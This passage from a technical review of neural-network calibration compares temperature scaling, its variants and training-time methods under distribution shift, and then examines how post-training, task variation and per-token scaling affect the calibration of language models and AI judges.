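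### Estimating the accuracy instead

Instead of using weights, one can estimate the network's accuracy on the target. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) takes an overall estimate from an existing method and uses it to estimate the accuracy in each confidence bin. If accuracy is 80% on the source and an estimated 60% on the target, the method multiplies every bin's source accuracy by 0.75, so a bin with 96% accuracy on the source has an estimated 72% on the target. It then chooses the temperature that best matches the target confidences to these estimates.

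This resembles expectation consistency, with an estimate in place of the measured accuracy. Its weakness is that if the estimate is 10 points too high, a temperature chosen to match it leaves the network about 10 points overconfident. Penso (2025) develops this approach in the thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* and reports that existing methods often fail when the gap between source and target is large.

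*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) fits the temperature of a general-purpose model on unlabelled test images so that the model's predictions come as close as possible to those of a network trained for the task. This helps when the general-purpose model spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes. But the task network tends to be overconfident after a distribution shift, and the fitted temperature transfers some of that overconfidence to the general-purpose model.

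### Learning from several known domains

A hospital network may have labelled scans from 20 hospitals and want to use its model in a 21st. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use the differences between the known domains to predict a temperature for new inputs:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature $\hat T_k$ on the labelled data of each domain $k$.
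2. Give every input from domain $k$ the value $\hat T_k$ as its target, and fit a linear regression from the network's last-layer features to these temperatures.
3. For a new input, compute the features, predict a temperature, and divide the logits by it.

The method needs no domain label for the new input. These are average ECEs per domain for a ResNet-50, in per cent, on domains that played no part in the fit:

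| Data | None | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with corruptions | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Microscope images of cells, new experiments | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Photographs of landmarks, new contributors | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The result for cells is impressive, because those shifts come from real laboratory experiments and the calibration data covered only four of them. The corruption result is a weaker test, because the known domains included the mildest and most severe versions of every corruption and the unseen ones lay in between. Some landmark domains had little more than 300 images spread over 20 bins, so noise alone could account for several points of their ECE.

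Yu and colleagues found improvements on more than half of the unseen domains and slightly worse calibration on the others. The gains were largest where one temperature did badly. On the domains used for the fit, the average ECE also fell, from 5.8% to 3.8% for the corrupted ImageNet images, so the price is mostly the labelled data from each domain. More flexible regressions did about as well as the linear one. (A linear regression can predict a negative temperature for a strange enough input, which would reverse the order of the classes, so it seems wise to set a minimum.)

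Their theory bounds the error on a new domain by the error on the known domains plus a distance between the new domain and the closest mixture of the known ones. The method therefore suits a 21st hospital whose patients and scanners resemble some blend of the first 20, but it may not suit one with an entirely new kind of scanner.

### Fitting the temperature to damaged images

Even with no information about the target data, one can expect most shifts to make the network less accurate. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) prepare for this by adding random pixel noise to the calibration images. They choose ten evenly spaced levels of accuracy, from the network's normal accuracy down to that of random guessing. For a ten-class network with an accuracy of 91%, these are 91%, 82%, 73% and so on down to 10%. They search for the amount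 of noise that produces each level, then fit one temperature to all ten copies of the calibration set combined.

They tested the temperature on other kinds of damage, such as rotation and shearing for CIFAR-10 and 19 corruptions for ImageNet. Here are six of the 11 networks, with ECEs in per cent averaged over all types and strengths:

| Dataset and network | None | Ordinary temperature | Temperature from noisy images |
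|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 |

The noisy images lowered the ECE for nine of the 11 networks, barely changed it for one, and doubled it for the ImageNet VGG19. In the last two rows, the ordinary temperature made calibration worse, presumably because it was below 1.

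On clean images, the new temperature left the ImageNet ResNet-50 about as badly calibrated as it was with no correction, because a temperature high enough for very noisy images makes the network underconfident on clean ones. Isotonic regression fitted to the same noisy images largely avoided this problem. It can lower the moderate confidences that corrupted images tend to get and leave the highest ones nearly unchanged. But its NLL on the corrupted images was worse, at 2.93 for the ResNet-50 compared with 2.65 for the new temperature.

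### Changing how the network learns

The strongest recent results without target data come from changing how the network is trained. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that shifts mostly alter fine detail in images, such as texture and noise, and that networks become overconfident by relying on it. The paper's method, FGR, uses JPEG's block-by-block compression to remove fine detail from a random share of the training images in each pass.

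On its own this made the network underconfident on normal images. So at every step FGR computes two gradients: $g$, from the main training loss on the mixture of images, and $c$, from a calibration loss on the unfiltered images. If following $g$ would increase the calibration loss, which is the case when $g \cdot c$ is negative, FGR uses

$$g - \frac{g\cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\,c$$

instead. This removes the harmful part of $g$ and leaves the rest. For a small enough step, the calibration loss then doesn't rise, to a first approximation. The guarantee covers only the training images, however, and a network can be well calibrated on those and overconfident on new ones.

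These are ECEs under shift, in per cent, with and without an ordinary temperature fitted afterwards:

| Test data | Ordinary training | With temperature | FGR | FGR with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 23.5 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 41.2 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | 25.8 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Office-Home, unseen style | 36.5 | 15.1 | 20.4 | 13.9 |

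FGR beats ordinary training by a wide margin on the corrupted images, even when both get a temperature. On Office-Home, a temperature removes nearly all of FGR's advantage. Other kinds of training also help. With a temperature, AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered images, had an ECE of 8.5% and an accuracy of 82% on corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with an accuracy of 75% for FGR. But AugMix did badly on tissue scans from a new hospital, where its accuracy was only 71%. FGR had an ECE of 2.4% on those scans, compared with 12.2% for ordinary training and 6.2% for ordinary training with a temperature.

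FGR does little harm on unshifted data. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, it gave an ECE of 0.65% on clean images and 6.8% on corrupted ones. Filtering without the gradient step gave 11.5% and 9.8%. Adding the two losses with a tuned weight gave 1.7% and 7.9%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the projection. Training takes 18% longer, and the method needs access to the training process, which people who use someone else's model don't have.

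### A temperature for each input

A single temperature is a compromise between easy and hard inputs. A small model can instead predict a temperature $T(x)$ for each input. Like a single temperature, this never changes a predicted class, but it can change how inputs rank by confidence even when there are only two classes. For example, two inputs with logit gaps of 4 and 2 have confidences of 98% and 88%. Temperatures of 4 and 1 change these to 73% and 88%. This reverses their order, which is useful if the first input really is more likely to be misclassified.

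In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) base the temperature on how typical an input is. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the classifier's features into a short code and reconstructs them, and fit a normal distribution to the codes of each class. A second small network takes the log-density of an input's code under each class's distribution and outputs the temperature $T(x)$. They train both networks on held-out data, with the NLL of the scaled predictions as part of the loss.

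These are their ECEs in per cent for classifiers trained with the usual loss:

| Dataset and network | None | One temperature | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 5.76 | 3.76 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10 corrupted, WideResNet | 15.70 | 12.19 | 12.03 |
| CIFAR-10 corrupted, ResNet-50 | 18.48 | 12.72 | 10.86 |
| CIFAR-100 corrupted, WideResNet | 18.63 | 12.28 | 12.17 |
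| CIFAR-100 corrupted, ResNet-50 | 24.27 | 11.78 | 11.69 |

Calibration improved on clean images. On corrupted images, three of the four gains over a single temperature were below 0.2 points, far less than the variation between runs. The method also ranked doubtful predictions slightly better. On a score for rejecting mistakes, where higher is better, the Tiny-ImageNet ResNet-50 got 79.8 without a temperature, 79.6 with one temperature and 81.3 with a temperature per input.

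Other versions compute the temperature from the prediction itself. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, use a neural network to compute a temperature for each prediction, and report better calibration than existing accuracy-preserving methods across many architectures and datasets. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses only two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It sets $T(x) = a\,(1-q(x)) + b$, where $q(x)$ is the input's confidence rank, scaled from 0 to 1, so the temperature can vary with confidence.

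Whether these corrections still work after the data shifts depends on the kind of shift. In the day and night example, the right temperature is 1.03 for day photographs and 8.17 for night photographs, so both stay right, without importance weights, if the share of night photographs rises from 50% to 90%. Under the two assumptions behind importance weighting, a correction that is right for every kind of input needs no update.

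If the calibration set contains no foggy photographs, its labels can't show which temperature suits fog. Two temperature models can assign the same temperature to every calibration photograph, yet one can assign 2 to a foggy photograph and the other 20. The more flexible the model, the more its temperatures can vary outside the calibration data. A single temperature is at least the same for foggy photographs as for the others.

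*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found something similar for labels that hide human disagreement. A per-input temperature fitted to majority votes did not help, because it reflected the model's uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. A single temperature fitted to softened labels lowered the ECE in all eight settings, by 9% to 77%.

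## Does one temperature calibrate a language model?

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns each token a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In language models, "temperature" usually means a setting that a user picks by hand, without labels, to make the text more or less random. It can also be a fitted correction, as elsewhere in this report, but that requires specifying what to calibrate. Next-token calibration means that tokens with a probability of 30% come next 30% of the time. Answer calibration means that answers with a confidence of 30% are right 30% of the time, however the model words them.

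### Cooling each token doesn't cool the whole text

For a single prediction, lowering the temperature never raises the entropy. For a text of several tokens it can. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 after a 0, and 0.51 after a 1. Dividing the logits by $T$ at both steps gives these entropies:

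| $1/T$ | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.691 | 0.366 | 1.058 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 30 | 0.769 | 0.541 | 0.416 | 0.957 |

As $1/T$ goes from 3 to 10, each separate distribution becomes more certain, yet the total rises from 1.058 to 1.077. Cooling makes a first token of 1 more common, and the token after a 1 is nearly a coin toss, while the token after a 0 is almost always another 0. (The explanation in the main text of the paper swaps these two cases. The appendix has them the right way round.)

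A whole-text temperature would raise the probability of each complete text to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to sum to 1. The entropy of the distribution over texts would fall steadily as $T$ was lowered, but for real texts the rescaling needs a sum over every possible text. The example has only four texts, and the most likely, 00, has a probability of 0.485. At $1/T = 10$, a whole-text temperature would produce 00 more than 99% of the time, while applying the same temperature to each token separately produces it 40% of the time. At still lower per-token temperatures, the model nearly always writes 11, which originally had a probability of only 0.26.

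The rise in entropy is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters for real language models. But the example shows that applying a temperature to each token is different from applying it to whole answers, so results about a single softmax may not hold for answers.

### Measuring confidence in an answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this difficulty. If the options are A to D, the answer is a single token, and a softmax over the four options' logits gives the confidence.

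On open-ended questions, a language model spreads the probability of one answer over many texts, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The usual solution is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 samples mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, with a sampling error of about 6 points. With ten samples, the error would be about 14 points.

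The sampling temperature affects this confidence. Suppose the answer depends on one token, and the model assigns 70% probability to Paris and 30% to Lyon. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the expected share of Paris answers to 84%.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 takes less compute, and it works even when a provider hides the logits. But the model generates this number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the shares of sampled answers.

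### What training does to calibration

An early study, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), found that BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models adapted to classification, were calibrated on the kind of text they were trained for, and that temperature scaling reduced the remaining error. On unfamiliar kinds of text, calibration improved with label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly uncertain labels.

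Developers build an assistant by pretraining a model to predict the next token of a huge collection of text, then post-training it to give answers that people like, often with reinforcement learning. In 2023 OpenAI reported that post-training had harmed the calibration of GPT-4. The harm varied a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where its confidence averaged 96%. At a similar confidence, its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

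*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested open answers much more broadly, across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models had about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and each gave 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than others.

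That is surprising, since pretraining rewards only the prediction of tokens. Their explanation starts from questions on which the largest group of answers has a share of $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Multiply the probability of every text in that group by $e^\tau$ and rescale. The average NLL changes by

$$\log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau$$

and the slope of this at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. So unless confidence equals accuracy, some small $\tau$ lowers the loss. With a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the best $\tau$ saves 0.023 per answer. Pretraining minimises this same loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds improvements that are easy to learn. (They prove that calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left. They have only partial proofs that pretraining gets there.)

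The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This seems plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a maths problem that the model solves by chain-of-thought reasoning, where it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Pretrained models that reasoned this way were indeed miscalibrated on maths. Unusually, they were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

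Post-trained models were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a pretrained Mistral model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. One likely reason is that post-training rewards good answers. If Paris has a 70% chance of being right, the model minimises the NLL by answering Paris 70% of the time, but it maximises a reward for right answers by answering Paris every time, which raises its confidence to 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%.

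A single temperature repairs only part of this damage. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model had an ECE of 19.5% after DPO, 11.3% with a temperature, and 2.4% after further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration. (Training on the calibration loss alone brought the ECE close to zero and the accuracy down to 25%, the level of random guessing.)

### One temperature for many tasks

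People use the same language model for law exams, trivia and arithmetic, which may need different corrections. In Nakkiran's experiments, post-trained models with chain-of-thought reasoning tended to be underconfident on school maths and overconfident on competition maths. Correcting this takes a temperature below 1 for school maths, to sharpen the probabilities, and above 1 for competition maths, to soften them.

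With labels for each task, one could simply fit a temperature per task. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, deal with tasks that have no labels. They train a small network on many labelled tasks to predict the temperature of a new one from its questions alone:

1. Run the language model on each question of a task and keep the features from its last layer.
2. Feed each question's features to the small network, which outputs one positive number.
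3. Average these numbers over the task's questions, and use the average as the temperature $\tau_k$ for all of task $k$.
4. Adjust the small network to lower the NLL of the labelled answers in the training tasks, plus a penalty that keeps the temperatures reasonable.

The method comes from variational inference, but it estimates one temperature per task instead of millions of weights. The approximate posterior for $\tau_k$ is a product of normal distributions, one for each of the task's $N_k$ questions, all with variance $\epsilon$. The product is also normal, and its mean is the average prediction and its variance is $\epsilon/N_k$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the 1,533 questions of a law exam, the standard deviation is 0.0026. Because this is so small, Shen and colleagues treat the temperature as a single number, which leaves only the prior as a penalty. Up to a constant and a weight, the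 penalty is $\tau_k/4 - \tfrac14\ln\tau_k$, which is lowest at $\tau_k = 1$.

They tested this on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, an assistant from 2023, with the 57 multiple-choice exams of the MMLU benchmark. Each exam in turn played the part of the new task:

| Correction | Average ECE | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 1.760 |
| One temperature from the other 56 exams | 11.9% | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 7.8% | 1.220 |
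| Temperature from the exam's own labels | 6.2% | 1.205 |

Thermometer comes close to the temperature fitted with labels. But the shared temperature achieves 71% of the possible improvement in ECE and 91% of that in NLL, so the best temperatures for the exams can't have differed much. On a more varied set of 23 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, the difference between Thermometer and the shared temperature was within noise for this model. For a different model, FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer did better on 20 of the 23 tasks.

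It adds only about 0.5% to the running time, and temperatures predicted with the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the 70-billion one. Fitting a temperature directly became the better option once a task had about 30 labels. (MC dropout was no alternative. Switching dropout on in LLaMA-2-Chat produced no variation between passes.)

No method that calibrates a model on a new task without labels can guarantee the result. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves this with two tasks that have identical inputs and model outputs, but where the answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Without labels the tasks are indistinguishable, so any method assigns both the same confidence, which is at least 25 points off for one of them. Thermometer works to the extent that new tasks resemble its training tasks.

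### A temperature for each token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, vary the temperature within a text. They argue that only a few tokens in an answer carry facts. A temperature fitted to all the tokens mostly suits the ordinary words and leaves the model overconfident about the facts.

Adaptive temperature scaling adds one more layer to the model, which takes the model's internal features as input and outputs a temperature for every token. The loss used to train this layer depends on whether the model's top token is right. If it is, the loss is the NLL times $1-\alpha$. If it is wrong, the loss is $\alpha$ times the average of $-\log q_v$ over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, which pulls the probabilities towards uniform.

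This is not a proper scoring rule, but a simple case suggests why it can work. Suppose the top token is right a fraction $a$ of the time and the other tokens share the remaining probability equally. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha(1-a)/V}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha(1-a)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Xie and colleagues used, this is $a + (1-a)/V$, which is almost exactly $a$ for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A larger $\alpha$ makes the model underconfident. At $\alpha = 0.6$, tokens that are right 80% of the time would get a confidence of 73%.

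They fitted all corrections on a general collection of instructions and answers, then tested them on other question sets. These are ECEs in per cent:

| Model and questions | None | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 29.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 22.1 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, TriviaQA | 15.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B, MMLU | 14.1 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
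| Qwen-Chat 7B, TriviaQA | 27.2 | 26.9 | 25.4 |

The single temperature does much worse in the first row, but most of the difference seems to come from the fitting data, not from the number of parameters. Shen and colleagues used the same model and the same exams, and their shared temperature reached 11.9%, slightly better than the 12.5% in the first row. (They average over exams while Xie and colleagues pool the questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.) Shen and colleagues fitted their temperature to the answers to other exams, while Xie and colleagues fitted theirs to every token of general text.

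For open questions, Xie and colleagues define confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This is a poor measure of confidence in the answer's meaning, because filler tokens count as much as the ones that carry the meaning. For example, if an answer has five filler tokens with a probability of 99% each and one token that names a city with a probability of 60%, the average is 92.5%.

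In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with sampled and grouped answers. They used three post-trained models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and drew ten answers per question. This time the single fitted temperature generally gave better calibration than the fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1 used in earlier work, and better than both adaptive temperature scaling and a form of vector scaling.

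It also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had a lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, for Qwen-2.5-7B, with entropy computed from the group shares. Guessing would score 0.5:

| Questions | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | Temperature per token | One fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.853 |
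| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.780 |

Temperature can change this score for a language model because it changes which answers the model samples, and therefore the groups. It couldn't change the score for an ordinary two-class classifier.

Lamb and colleagues attribute the result to filler words, which also motivated adaptive temperature scaling. A flexible method can lower its loss by fitting these frequent words closely, without improving calibration on the meaning of the answer. They report evidence that this happens. A single temperature can't adjust to filler words separately.

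The two papers don't flatly contradict each other, because they address different situations. Lamb and colleagues split each question set into a calibration part and a test part, so they fitted and tested the temperature on the same task. Xie and colleagues wanted a correction that works on tasks it wasn't fitted to. Lamb's comparison is more relevant for someone with labelled examples of the task. It also uses newer models and a better measure of confidence.

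### Confidence as a stated number

Some of the most recent tests rely on confidence that the model states as a number. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) covers two small OpenAI models from 2025, with corrections fitted on 1,000 labelled examples from each dataset. For these tasks, which involve rating texts, the ECEs in per cent include:

| Model and dataset | None | Temperature | Platt scaling |
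|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, emotional dominance | 62.4 | 35.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, emotional dominance | 44.6 | 32.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, edited headlines | 32.9 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5-nano, edited headlines | 27.0 | 13.0 | 0.8 |

The first row shows a limit of temperature scaling. A stated confidence has only two outcomes, right and wrong, so dividing its log-odds by any $T$ can't move it from above 50% to below. After scaling, the Brier score in that row was 0.251, almost exactly the 0.25 of a constant 50%, so the fit had evidently pushed the temperature close to infinity. An ECE of 35.1% at a constant 50% implies an accuracy of about 15%, so the confidences were still far too high. Platt scaling could lower them further because it has an offset.

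The same offset becomes a weakness when the labels come from a different task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* is an audit, from September 2026, of AI judges, language models that grade the answers of other models. It covers 13 judges and eight domains, including maths, code and summaries. Each judge stated a probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, for 1,176 transfers in all. These are the results for the main set of 448:

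| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| One temperature from all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling learns how often a judge's answers are right in the old domain, and that rate is often different in the new one. A temperature can't capture that rate. Fitting a new temperature on sixteen labels from the new domain gave the best result, though the intervals around the shares in the last column overlap (2% to 26% for the temperature borrowed from the old domain and 0% to 24% for the new one).

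The evidence for strong models is limited. The eight judges in the main set have at most about 7 billion parameters, and each test used only 24 answers. On four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowed Platt scaling made 55% of the transfers worse. The only frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in 2025), had the best uncorrected Brier score, 0.232. Borrowed Platt scaling worsened that score by 0.052 on average, and Platt scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount.

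Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions. The audit included a rule that accepts an answer if the judge's confidence is at least 50%. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains lowered many scores below that threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would have left all these decisions unchanged.
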